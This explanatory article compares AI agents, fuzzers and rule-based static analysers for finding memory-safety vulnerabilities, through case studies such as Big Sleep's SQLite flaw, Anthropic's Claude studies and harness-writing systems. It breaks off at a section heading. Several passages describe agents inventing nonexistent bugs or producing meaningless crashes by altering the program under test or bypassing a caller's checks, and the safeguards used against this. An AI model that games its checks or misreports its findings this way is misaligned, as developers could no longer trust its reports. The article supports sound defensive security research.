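# AI agents that search for software vulnerabilities by running code, compared with fuzzers and rule-based static analysis

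## What are fuzzers, static analysers and AI agents?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm, for instance by reading private data or disabling a service. *Vulnerabilities*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the definition used for the public catalogue of these flaws: a weakness in code that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Each entry in the catalogue has an identifier called a CVE.

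Fuzzers and static analysers are automatic tools that developers have long used to look for vulnerabilities. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. A static analyser examines the code without running it. An AI agent, a newer tool, is a language model that reads the code, writes its own inputs, runs the program on them and uses the results to choose what to try next.

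### Memory-safety bugs

Much of the work concerns memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. They occur mainly in C and C++, where programmers must keep track of where each piece of data ends and how long it remains valid. In *MallocSan*, Belkhiri, Dagenais and Lamothe (2026) distinguish spatial errors, where the program reaches outside the object it meant to use, from temporal errors, where it uses an object after releasing its memory.

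Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, is a well-known spatial error. OpenSSL accepted a length that did not match the data it came with, according to MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of weakness types. OpenSSL therefore returned whatever lay next in memory, which could include private cryptographic keys. Thieves used the flaw to take personal data, including millions of hospital patient records, according to a report by the US agencies CISA and NSA summarised in Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025). Writing out of bounds can be worse than reading out of bounds because it often lets an attacker run their own code.

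The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors depends on whose software is counted. Belkhiri and colleagues cite 65–70% for the major operating-system and browser vendors, whose products contain a great deal of C and C++. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) puts the share at about a third of all recorded CVEs. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the highest-ranked memory error, the out-of-bounds write, is fifth, behind three web flaws and missing authorization. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share in Android fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, after Google moved much of its new code to Rust, a language that rules out most such errors.

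### Why many of them stay silent

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes and then writes 70. The six extra bytes usually land in memory that also belongs to the program, so the processor allows the write and the program keeps running with the adjacent data damaged. The damage may show up much later, in an unrelated part of the code, or never. Reading too far is even harder to notice because it damages nothing. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) points out that most read overflows do not crash the program. Heartbleed, a read overflow in OpenSSL, was in released versions for two years.

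Sources differ on how often memory errors crash a program. MITRE's *CWE-805* states that buffer overflows generally lead to crashes, while *IdSan* (2020), a paper on checking compiled programs, states that memory errors generally do not crash the program directly. Both can be right, because a crash may well happen eventually, but a tool that observes one short run will miss it unless it happens during that run.

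A sanitizer is a check that the compiler builds into a program to stop it as soon as it misuses memory. AddressSanitizer, which comes with the two main free C compilers, keeps a map of which addresses are valid and places forbidden strips around each object. Before the program reads or writes an address, the added code checks the map, and at the first invalid access the program prints a report and exits. According to LLVM's manual, *AddressSanitizer*, the report gives the kind of error, the line that caused it and the place where the program reserved the memory. The program typically runs at half its normal speed. The sanitizer's makers say it raises no false alarms, but it does miss some errors, such as an access that jumps over the forbidden strip and lands inside another valid object. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, reports that it doesn't catch every unsafe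 access but catches many, including ones that would not have crashed the original program.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides that a run has revealed a bug. The simplest oracle is a crash, and a sanitizer report is a more sensitive one. Neither detects logic bugs, in which a program breaks its intended rules without misusing memory, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoices. To detect those, a tool needs some description of what the program should do.

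### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A fuzzer produces bytes, but most functions expect more specific input, so someone has to write a fuzz harness. This is a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's output to the function under test. According to *libFuzzer*, LLVM's manual for its fuzzer of the same name, the harness should tolerate any input, run fast and behave the same way each time it receives the same input.

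The fuzzer starts from a corpus of sample inputs, such as a few small image files for a graphics library. It takes one, changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit or inserting a byte, and runs the harness on the result. Extra instructions added by the compiler record which parts of the code the run reached. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the corpus to be mutated later. Otherwise, it discards the input. The fuzzer repeats this process with no natural stopping point, saving each input that makes the oracle report a failure.

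Keeping inputs that reach new code makes this more efficient than blind guessing. LLVM's manual has a toy function that fails only when the first three bytes of the input hold three particular values. Blind guessing would need about 16.8 million attempts on average (256 × 256 × 256). But each correct byte opens a new branch of the code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and has only the next byte to find. libFuzzer also guides its mutations with the values that the program compares, which helps here. In the manual's sample run, which begins with an empty corpus, the last logged event before the failure is at input number 1,832. Some fuzzers instead build every input from scratch according to the rules of a format. Groß, Koch and colleagues explain in *FUZZILLI* that these inputs are well formed by design, whereas random changes to something like source code mostly produce text that the program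 rejects immediately.

Böck combined these parts to test whether fuzzing could have found Heartbleed. The harness was a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL connected to each other, and the only seed was the first message they exchanged. With AddressSanitizer compiled in, the fuzzer american fuzzy lop reached its first crash after about six hours, and AddressSanitizer's report pointed to the faulty function. Böck tried not to use knowledge of the bug, but knew there was one to find. The fuzzer was also barely known, and much harder to use, when Heartbleed was disclosed.

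Most of the human effort in fuzzing goes into writing the harness and investigating crashes. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) lists the tasks: reading the documentation to learn how to call the library, writing the harness, setting up the sanitizers, and working out whether each crash is new. A crash always shows that something went wrong, but the fault is sometimes in the harness rather than the program under test, because the harness calls the library in a way it does not allow.

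### Static analysis and agents

According to *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, a sanitizer gives a precise result for one run, whereas static analysis covers every possible run. Static analysis can therefore examine code that no test has reached, but it has to approximate, so it also flags correct code. A rule check is a static analysis that applies fixed, written rules and gives the same result each time on the same code. Rule checks need little setup and finish on their own, so they suit continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and checking of a program at each change. Fuzzing typically comes later, on released software, because of its running cost, according to Hassler and colleagues. A team can still rerun a fuzzer's saved inputs in CI to check that old bugs have not come back.

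A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions, memory and tools such as a file reader and a command line. The model requests an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. Some systems use language models differently. CERT Polska's fuzzing system, fuzzlab, calls a model at set points to write harnesses and sort crashes, but a fixed procedure determines the order of steps, and CERT Polska says it is not a general-purpose agent.

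### One flaw, three tools

The function below reads a name from a file. It is a simpler relative of an example in MITRE's CWE-130.

```c
void read_name(const unsigned char *record) {
    char name[64];
    int length = record[0];            /* length stated in the file */
    memcpy(name, record + 1, length);  /* copies that many bytes */
    show(name);
}
```

The first byte of the record gives the length of the name. This length can be as large as 255, but the buffer `name` holds only 64 bytes, and the code doesn't check that the name fits. The fix is to add a line that checks both that the name fits in the buffer and that the record contains that many bytes.

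A fuzzer with a suitable harness would find this bug quickly. Of the 256 values the first byte can take, 191 are too large, so random mutation soon hits one, and the sanitizer stops the program at the copy. Coverage helps the fuzzer get inputs as far as this function, but it doesn't help find the overlong copy, which runs exactly the same lines as a proper one. If a checksum guarded the file, nearly every mutated input would fail there, and developers would have to disable the checksum for testing. The developer gets the sanitizer's report and a reproducer (the saved input, which triggers the failure again on demand), but a person still has to work out why the failure happened.

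A rule check could flag the same line without running the program. One common kind of rule traces data from a "source" (here, the file) to a "sink" (here, the size of a copy) and gives a warning if the code doesn't check the data in between. The developer receives the line number and the name of the rule. This warning is a candidate, meaning a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. If the only code that calls `read_name` already rejects long names, the function is fragile but no attacker can exploit it.

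An agent might start by reading the function and noticing the missing comparison, which is as far as the rule check goes. It would then find the code that calls `read_name`, write a file with an excessive length, and run a build of the program with the sanitizer enabled. If the program stops, the developer gets a reproducer and a sanitizer report, as with the fuzzer, plus a written explanation of the cause. If the program rejects the file, the agent can read the error message and revise its guess. The explanation is less reliable than the run, because a model can misdescribe a bug it has triggered. The run also needs checking, because the agent may have called `read_name` directly and bypassed the check in its caller, which is the same mistake as writing a faulty harness. If the agent reports a bug after only reading the code, the developer has just another candidate to confirm.

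### Four meanings of "finding rate"

People who compare these tools often speak of how much each one "finds", and they may have any of four quantities in mind.

Take an invented program with 10 real bugs, and a tool that makes 20 reports about it, of which 6 are real and describe 6 different bugs. The detection rate is the share of known bugs that the tool finds: 6 of 10, or 60%. The true positive rate, as security teams use the term, is the share of reviewed reports that prove real: 6 of 20, or 30%. (Statisticians call the first recall and the second precision.)

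The true positive rate and the detection rate have the same numerator but different denominators, so neither determines the other. If a program had ten bugs, a tool that made only one report, which was correct, would have a true positive rate of 100% and a detection rate of 10%. A tool that flagged every line would find all ten bugs, but it would be useless because almost all of its reports would be false.

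Yield is the number of new bugs found per unit of time or money. If the tool in the example ran for two days and the developers already knew about four of its six bugs, its yield was one new bug a day. The rediscovery rate is the share of repeated runs in which a tool finds the same bug. It matters for fuzzers and agents because their searches involve chance. A bug found in one run out of ten has a rediscovery rate of 10%, and anyone who ran the tool once would probably have missed it. A rule check reports the same things every time it runs on unchanged code, including false alarms, so its perfect repeatability doesn't show that its reports are accurate.

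Each quantity also needs its own kind of evidence. Measuring a detection rate requires a program with a list of known bugs. Hassler and colleagues used Magma, a benchmark whose makers put 112 publicly known bugs back into seven open-source programs. Measuring a true positive rate requires people to read reports, which is slow. Two of the researchers each spent about twenty hours on 424 static-analysis reports from functions that held a known bug, and confirmed that 35 of the reports described that bug. They do not present this 8% as a general true positive rate, because they selected the reports by location and some of the others may describe real bugs that are not on the list.

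The same study shows that a tool can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Flawfinder, a static analyser that searches for the names of risky functions, was the cheapest per bug at 0.0003 cents of electricity, against 58.5 cents for the fuzzer AFL++. The bugs were already known, so these costs are related to yield but don't measure it directly. Flawfinder's figure also depends on automatic matching of reports to bugs, which credited it with 21 of the 112 bugs, but the researchers could confirm only five when they read the reports themselves.

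## How does an AI agent search for a crash?

An AI agent looks for a crash by guessing where a program might have a flaw and testing the guess on the running program. In most published systems, the agent reads some code, forms a hypothesis about what is wrong with it, and writes an input that should trigger the flaw. It runs the input on an isolated copy of the program built with a sanitizer, then reads the output and revises the hypothesis or the input. It repeats these steps until it has a reproducer to report, gives up, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

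### Choosing where to look

A browser or an operating system contains far more code than one agent can examine closely, so developers have to decide where each run begins. One option is to start from a recent code change. Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, was originally given such a change and asked to look for related problems that remained in the code, which security researchers call variant analysis. Project Zero considered this a better task for the models of 2024 than an open-ended search, because the agent begins with a concrete theory that a bug like the earlier one probably exists somewhere else. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, also start their agents from old bugs and have them test each hypothesis by running code. Big Sleep has since become part of Chrome's routine testing, and according to Google's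 *Stronger with every update* (2026), it runs every 24 hours on all code changes.

The other option is to divide the program among many agents. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. Claude first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Without this division, many copies of the same model would keep finding the same bug. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, does much the same, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Each of its agents works on one file in its own temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer.

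### What the tools are for

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a framework in which Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero gave a language model the kinds of tools that human security researchers use. A code browser shows the source of a function and lists the places that use it, so the agent can trace a value back from a risky line to the point where it enters the program. A Python interpreter lets the agent do exact arithmetic and generate inputs that are too long or intricate to write out reliably. A debugger runs the program on an input, pauses it at lines the agent chooses, and shows the values of variables there. If nothing crashes, the agent can find out whether the input missed the suspicious line or reached it with harmless values. The agent uses a reporter to announce success or give up. If it announces success, a separate part of the scaffold checks that the program really crashed.

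Each attempt had up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would work through several hypotheses within one attempt, but this proved very inefficient, so they ran many independent attempts.

To measure how well this worked, they used CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs with planted flaws that Meta published for testing language models. In one category, the model had to produce an input that crashed the program. It had 20 tries per program, with AddressSanitizer on. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, crashed 32% of the programs when it saw only the source code and 55% when it had the tools. The tools may not account for the whole difference, because the source-only prompt also forbade the model to write out any reasoning.

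More recent scaffolds are simpler. Anthropic's consists of little more than a container and Claude Code, the company's general programming agent. The container is an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code and has no internet access. The agent works mainly through a shell, or command line. It can search files, run the program, add code that prints intermediate values, and start a debugger.

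### Why running the code filters out invented bugs

A language model can describe a nonexistent bug as fluently as a real one. Mozilla used earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to look for flaws in high-risk Firefox code by reading it. The results showed some promise but contained too many false alarms to use at scale. Mozilla writes that agents able to create and run test cases "completely changed" this, and it also credits the large improvement in models over the same period.

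Running a test filters out false claims about memory errors. If a name really can overrun its buffer, some input will make AddressSanitizer stop the program at the copy. No such input exists if the model made the bug up. The agent has to produce the input, and the sanitizer's result does not depend on how convincing the agent's explanation is. Carlini and colleagues write that sanitizers "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They cite 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers, all of which proved to be real. This 100% true positive rate covers only the reports that Anthropic sent and does not measure how many suspicions the agents dropped along the way.

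A crash can be genuine without being the kind of flaw anyone was looking for, so "perfectly" is a bit strong. In the CyberSecEval 2 tests, some programs contained an assertion, a line that deliberately stops the program when a condition fails. Very simple inputs could trigger it, and this counted as a crash even though it was not the flaw the model was supposed to find. After Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's detection rate with tools fell from 76% to the 55% given above.

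An agent can also cause a meaningless crash by changing the program. To prevent this, Mozilla restricts its agents when they look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process that handles web pages. They may alter the browser's code, but the altered code may run only inside the sandbox. The test assumes that an attacker has already taken over that process and could therefore change its code too. As a final check, Anthropic has a new agent read the finished report and judge whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

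Some systems rely more on a second review of their findings than on running code. In 2026, Google built an agent to search all of Chrome by reading the source code without running it. A separate "critic" agent then helps filter out false alarms, using developers' notes about which parts of Chrome should trust which others.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a crash, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the input alone may be wrong. Maintainers therefore receive some reports of real bugs without a reproducer. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* describes a buffer overflow in OpenSC, a program for smart cards, that Claude found by reading the code and nobody had yet reproduced. OpenSC's maintainer rated it a low-severity vulnerability, and it has a CVE.

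### The SQLite flaw of 2024

In early October 2024, Google Project Zero told the developers of SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, about a memory-safety bug that the AI agent Big Sleep had found. The developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. As far as the team knew, this was the first publicly reported case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in such widely used software.

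The flaw involved a field that normally holds the number of a column in a table. SQLite also stores −1 there to mark a special case, which one function did not handle. The function used the value to calculate a position in an array and wrote just before the start of the array, which could damage a nearby pointer.

Big Sleep, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, began with a fairly large recent change to the way SQLite plans queries. It summarised the change, guessed that the code might mishandle certain conditions in a query, and chose two functions to inspect. After more reading, it adapted a test that came with the change and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed an extension that this build of SQLite lacked. The agent worked this out from the error message, searched the source for a built-in feature that could replace the extension, and wrote a new test that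 used it.

The new test reached the code that the agent wanted to examine, and the program then entered another function, which contained the flaw. An assertion stopped the program there because the researchers had enabled SQLite's internal checks. A normal release build would have continued and written to the wrong place in memory.

Big Sleep had therefore set out to find one bug and found a slightly different one, only loosely related to the change it started from. Its hypothesis was quite vague until the crash gave it a line number and a failed condition to reason from. Its explanations then became much better. It identified the cause, wrote a test for exactly that cause, and produced a summary that the researchers considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. They thought the sequence of steps read a little like a human researcher's work. But they describe only one successful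 run and do not state how many other runs found nothing.

People had been fuzzing SQLite for years, so the researchers looked into why fuzzing had missed the bug. The main reason was the choice of fuzz harnesses. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, used a harness that left out the extension containing the flaw. Another harness contained an older version of the function that didn't have the bug. Another setup could fuzz the same program that Big Sleep had tested, but few people appear to have used it.

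The team then ran AFL (american fuzzy lop), the fuzzer from the Heartbleed experiment, on the right program with starting inputs that contained the relevant keywords. It had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. They also tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the crashing one, because code coverage was not a reliable guide to this bug.

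The researchers acknowledged that AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, because random changes mostly produce invalid queries. In 2024, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed for its target would probably be at least as effective as their agent at finding vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's February 2026 study

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had used the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model, released the same day, to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They put the model in a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects and standard tools, including Python, debuggers and fuzzers. They built no custom scaffold and gave the model no special instructions on how to use the tools, to test what it could do "out of the box".

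Anthropic's team searched for memory corruption because crashes and sanitizer reports make it easier to confirm than logic bugs. Not every crash is a serious vulnerability, so Claude reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, a member of the team or an outside researcher checked each of the 500 vulnerabilities.

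The total is a count of confirmed bugs, and none of the four finding rates can be calculated from it. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many candidates failed the checks or the cost of the search. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for the false-positive rate but published no figure.

One of the three bugs that the study describes in more detail was in GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but found nothing significant. It then went through the project's change history, which a fuzzer does not use, and found a security fix. As VentureBeat explains, the fix had added a missing bounds check to some font-handling code, and Claude found a call to the same function in another file that still lacked the check. Claude confirmed the bug by writing a file that crashed GhostScript. This was variant analysis, as with SQLite, but here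 Claude chose the method itself.

Fuzzing and general reading of the code also failed on OpenSC. Claude then searched for calls to functions that often cause trouble, and found several consecutive calls to `strcat`, a C function that joins pieces of text without checking that the result fits in the buffer. Claude concluded that the text could overflow the buffer. Carlini and colleagues found that existing fuzzers had rarely executed this line, because an input has to satisfy many conditions to reach it. A fuzzer would have needed starting inputs that already met most of those conditions, or a harness that called the code more directly.

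Searching for `strcat` does not require AI. Flawfinder, a static analyser in Hassler and colleagues' comparison, looks for risky functions by name. An agent is useful here only if it can also show that the text can overflow the buffer, and some readers doubted that it had. Joe Malcolm (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list on 20 February that none of the three bugs appeared to have a CVE. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, replied by quoting the OpenSC fix, whose author called `strcat` a magnet for static analysis tools and CVEs. Schwartz took this to mean that the maintainers had made a change they considered pointless to stop the reports. That is a guess about their motives, and it does not show whether the overflow was real. Carlini and colleagues state that they validated every bug extensively before reporting it.

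The last example, CGIF, is a library for GIF images that relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. Claude recognised that this can fail with LZW, the compression method that GIF uses. LZW builds a table of sequences that have already appeared in the data, and when the table is full it adds an extra code to the output. The compressed data can then be larger than the original and overflow the buffer. Claude also produced an input that demonstrated the overflow, which surprised the researchers more than the discovery itself.

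Carlini and colleagues argue that a fuzzer could run every line of CGIF and take every branch without finding this bug, because the overflow depends on a very specific sequence of operations. Coverage doesn't help a fuzzer find the overlong copy in `read_name` either, but the fuzzer soon triggers that bug by chance. It is very unlikely to trigger the CGIF bug that way. The argument is plausible, but the researchers do not report fuzzing CGIF to check it.

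### Is an agent just an expensive fuzzer?

A fuzzer tries a huge number of inputs and chooses them almost blindly. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* gives a speed of millions of inputs per second. An agent makes far fewer trials because it has to read and reason before each one, which costs money. In the spring of 2026, Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

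One objection is that an agent is only an expensive fuzzer, since both feed inputs to a program until an oracle detects a failure, and agents sometimes run fuzzers themselves. If the objection is right, spending the same money on more fuzzing would find the same bugs.

The SQLite case gives the objection some support. Fuzzers had missed the flaw largely because nobody had aimed a suitable one at the right code, and the Big Sleep team thought that a target-specific fuzzer might do just as well. But someone has to build that fuzzer, which takes skill and time. Big Sleep did some similar work itself when it replaced the missing extension. An extra 150 CPU-hours of computing did not make up for the lack of a suitable fuzzer, although that is only about six days on a single processor core.

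The bugs in GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF are harder to explain this way. Claude found them by using, respectively, an old fix, a list of risky functions and knowledge of a compression method, none of which a coverage-guided fuzzer uses. Claude had already tried fuzzing GhostScript and OpenSC without success, though the study doesn't state for how long. Human experts work similarly. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla's view that elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't, "largely by reasoning through the source code".

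Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for automated bug-finding systems, tested the objection more directly by giving a fuzzer more computing time. The team ran Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, on 22 open-source projects with 54 known vulnerabilities. Jazzer triggered 8 of them (15%) with 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target, and still only 8 with 50 cores for 24 hours. Half the targets had reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes. The team's own system, which combines agents with Jazzer, triggered 41 (76%) in its best configuration. Running it with leading commercial models cost about $2,400 to $3,100, compared with $3,264 for the larger fuzzing run.

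On this benchmark, spending more on fuzzing did not produce the gains that adding agents did. However, the benchmark may favour agents, because many of its bugs need an input with a valid internal structure, such as a well-formed archive, which random mutation rarely produces. Team Atlanta also assembled the benchmark and planted 15 of the 54 bugs. Its system includes a fuzzer, so the 76% does not measure what agents can do alone.

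Google still finds fuzzers especially effective at exposing bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of Chrome's code, or from combinations of seemingly unrelated operations. An agent that looks for a plausible flaw has little reason to try such a combination, whereas a fuzzer may try it by chance. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months of 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the specialised fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Groß considers it too early to compare their costs per bug, because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

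## How do agents and fuzzers work together?

Many developers combine agents and fuzzers because the two have different strengths. In most published systems, a language model writes fuzz harnesses, supplies starting inputs, or picks suspicious places in the code for the fuzzer to test. In each case, the test for a bug is still whether the program crashes or a sanitizer reports an error.

### Writing fuzz harnesses

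A fuzzer can find bugs only in code that its harness calls, and many library functions have no harness. In August 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz team announced that it was using a language model to write harnesses.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides fuzzing into the steps a developer would take. The model drafts a harness from a function's source and examples of code that calls it, then fixes any compiler errors. A short test run exposes obvious mistakes. For example, one SQLite harness tried to open data in a table that did not exist, and the model added code to create the table. The fuzzer then runs the harness for much longer, and the model judges whether each crash comes from the library or the harness.

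By November 2024, the generated harnesses had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects, and fuzzers using them had found 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and Google believes that none of the existing harnesses could have found it. Another was in cJSON, a small JSON library, in a function that a human-written harness already called. A second harness with a different setup can still find vulnerabilities in code that the first one covers.

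In this arrangement, the model writes the harnesses that determine which bugs the fuzzer can find. Google did not run a controlled comparison, but the older harnesses provide a rough one, because fuzzers had already spent hundreds of thousands of hours on these projects without finding the 26 bugs. New harnesses written by people might have found them too. Twenty-six is also a small number compared with the 11,000 or more vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix in eight years. People still had to review the model's judgement of each crash.

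Fuzzlab, the system from CERT Polska, uses machine-learning models to rank a project's functions by risk. The models use several dozen signals, such as how heavily a function uses dangerous memory operations and how often developers have changed it. A language model then writes harnesses for high-risk functions that lack one. If a harness stops reaching new code in the first 30% of its planned running time, the language model rewrites it. Pilot runs found vulnerabilities in ModSecurity, a firewall for web servers, and in Oracle VirtualBox. CERT Polska describes the system as a proof of concept.

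### FuzzAgent and the problem of faulty harnesses

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole fuzzing process, starting with only a library's source code. Separate agents compile the library, collect sample inputs, write a harness and start the fuzzer. The fuzzer runs until the program crashes, the harness stops reaching new code, or time runs out. If there is no crash, another agent looks for a large gap in coverage and works out which library functions the next harness should call and in what order.

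One harness for the compression library zlib called the main compression function but never set an optional file header, so the code that handles headers never ran. The fuzzer could not reach that code by changing the input, because the harness determined which functions ran. The coverage agent traced the problem to a missing function call, which the next harness included.

Generated harnesses also cause many misleading crashes. In a test on libaom, a video library, one harness could use either of two image formats but always allocated only enough memory for the smaller one. With the larger format, the library read past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer correctly reported an overflow deep inside the library, but the bug was in the harness. PromeFuzz, an earlier system, uses a model to judge each crash from the sanitizer's report and summaries of the documentation, and it wrongly classified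 this one as a library bug.

FuzzAgent's crash agent gathers more evidence before it decides whether the harness or the library is at fault. It reduces the harness to the part that causes the crash, reruns it in a debugger and records the values involved, such as the image format and the buffer size. It then looks up the library's rules for those values, which may be documented far from the function that crashed. If the harness broke a rule, the agent sends it back for correction. If the harness followed the rules and the library still failed, the agent reports a candidate bug.

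Lyu and colleagues ran FuzzAgent on 20 libraries, five times each for 24 hours. It recorded 1,098 crash reports and reduced them to 128 candidates, of which 102 proved to be real, previously unknown bugs. That is a true positive rate of 80%. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them. On the same libraries, apart from a few they could not handle, three earlier systems that also use models to write harnesses did far worse:

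| System | Candidates | Real bugs | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 80% |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 6% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 0.9% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 0.3% |

The researchers caught 20 of FuzzAgent's 26 false alarms themselves and dropped the other six after hearing from maintainers. In 12 of the 20, the agent had failed to find the relevant rule, and in the other eight it had drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence. When the researchers replaced the agent's model, DeepSeek V3.2, with the newer GLM-5.2, the agent classified 14 of the 20 correctly. A better model would not have helped with some of the six that maintainers responded to, because the rule was not written down anywhere.

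An attacker cannot always reach a real bug in a library. Lyu and colleagues found that seven of the 21 bugs in libaom could be triggered through the library's own command-line programs. The other 14 matter only if another program calls the library in much the same way as the harness did.

As with OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzer produces the crash and the model determines what code the fuzzer can reach. The researchers tested the model's contribution by removing parts of the system, but measured the effect on coverage rather than bugs. Without the coverage agent, FuzzAgent reached 18.5% fewer branches (a branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code). In a separate test, harnesses reached about half as many branches when the model did not first work out which library calls depend on which others. Coverage depended more on the choice of harnesses than on chance during fuzzing. It varied by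 about 10% between sets of harnesses that the model wrote independently, and by only about 1% between repeated runs with the same set.

With harnesses written by a model, FuzzAgent reached 45% more branches in total than OSS-Fuzz's existing human-written harnesses, for an average of $3.17 per library in model fees. But on OpenSSL, the existing harnesses reached about twice as many branches as FuzzAgent's. The existing harnesses found no new bugs in any of the 20 libraries, which is weak evidence against them, because OSS-Fuzz has run such harnesses for years and developers have fixed much of what they found.

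### Supplying the starting inputs

A model can also suggest starting inputs for the fuzzer, without changing the harness. The fuzzer is more likely to trigger a bug if one of its starting inputs is already close to one that triggers it, as the Big Sleep team concluded about SQLite.

*SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents to write such inputs, which fuzzing researchers call seeds. SeedSmith requires a target function. The first agent searches the code between the harness and that function, and reports how an input can reach the function and what would make it fail. The second agent, which runs on a cheaper model, turns the report into Python scripts that build the input files. The scripts can use existing software to produce images or archives, which a model can't reliably write byte by byte. SeedSmith tries the files on a build with a sanitizer and lets the agent revise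 its scripts for up to ten rounds. If nothing crashes, SeedSmith passes all the files to an ordinary fuzzer.

One of the test bugs was in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files. One function could leave entries in a list empty, and another used the entries without checking them. The agent found the connection by reading both functions. A fuzzer's coverage data would not have shown that an empty entry was dangerous.

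The researchers tested SeedSmith on 23 bugs from Magma, the benchmark of restored bugs that Hassler and colleagues also used. They ran each of four fuzzers on each bug ten times, for 24 hours each time. Adding SeedSmith's files to the default seeds made AFL++ trigger the bugs 11.51 times faster on average, and AFLGo, which steers its search towards a chosen function, 14.66 times faster. The time needed to trigger a known bug is not one of the four finding rates. The detection rate changed much less. Together, the four fuzzers triggered 22 of the 23 bugs with SeedSmith's files and 20 with the default seeds alone.

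The large speed-ups come mainly from five bugs that the model's own files triggered before the fuzzer had changed anything. Zhu and colleagues count each of these as taking one second, so if the default seeds failed to trigger one in the full 24 hours, it enters the average as a speed-up of 86,400 times. For the other 18 bugs, the average speed-up, recalculated from the times in the paper, is about 1.1 times for AFL++ and 1.8 times for AFLGo. SeedSmith's main achievement on Magma was therefore finding five bugs with the model alone, rather than making the fuzzers much faster.

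The fuzzer had a larger role on ARVO, a collection of real bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. The researchers ran AFL++ and another directed fuzzer, AFLRun, on 115 of them. SeedSmith's files led to crashes for 16 bugs that neither fuzzer had triggered with the default seeds. The files triggered three of the 16 immediately, and the fuzzers had to mutate the files to trigger the other 13. With SeedSmith's files, AFL++ detected 38 of the 115 bugs (33%), up from 26 (23%).

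The fuzzers also triggered eight bugs only with the default seeds. Average times for these eight were close to the 24-hour limit, as they were for many of the 16, so chance probably explains some of the differences in both directions. For bugs that the fuzzers triggered with either set of seeds, the speed-up was about 1.5 to 1.7 times and not statistically significant.

SeedSmith uses static analysis to give its first agent an outline of the route to the target function. Zhu and colleagues also tested the system without this outline, and AFL++ then took about 30 times as long, on average, to trigger eight Magma bugs. Most of the increase was because the model's files no longer triggered three of the bugs immediately.

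On Magma, SeedSmith took an average of 11 minutes and $5.28 per target, which is little compared with a day of fuzzing. But the researchers gave it the function where each known bug causes a crash, so anyone searching for unknown bugs needs another way to choose the function.

### Picking suspicious places

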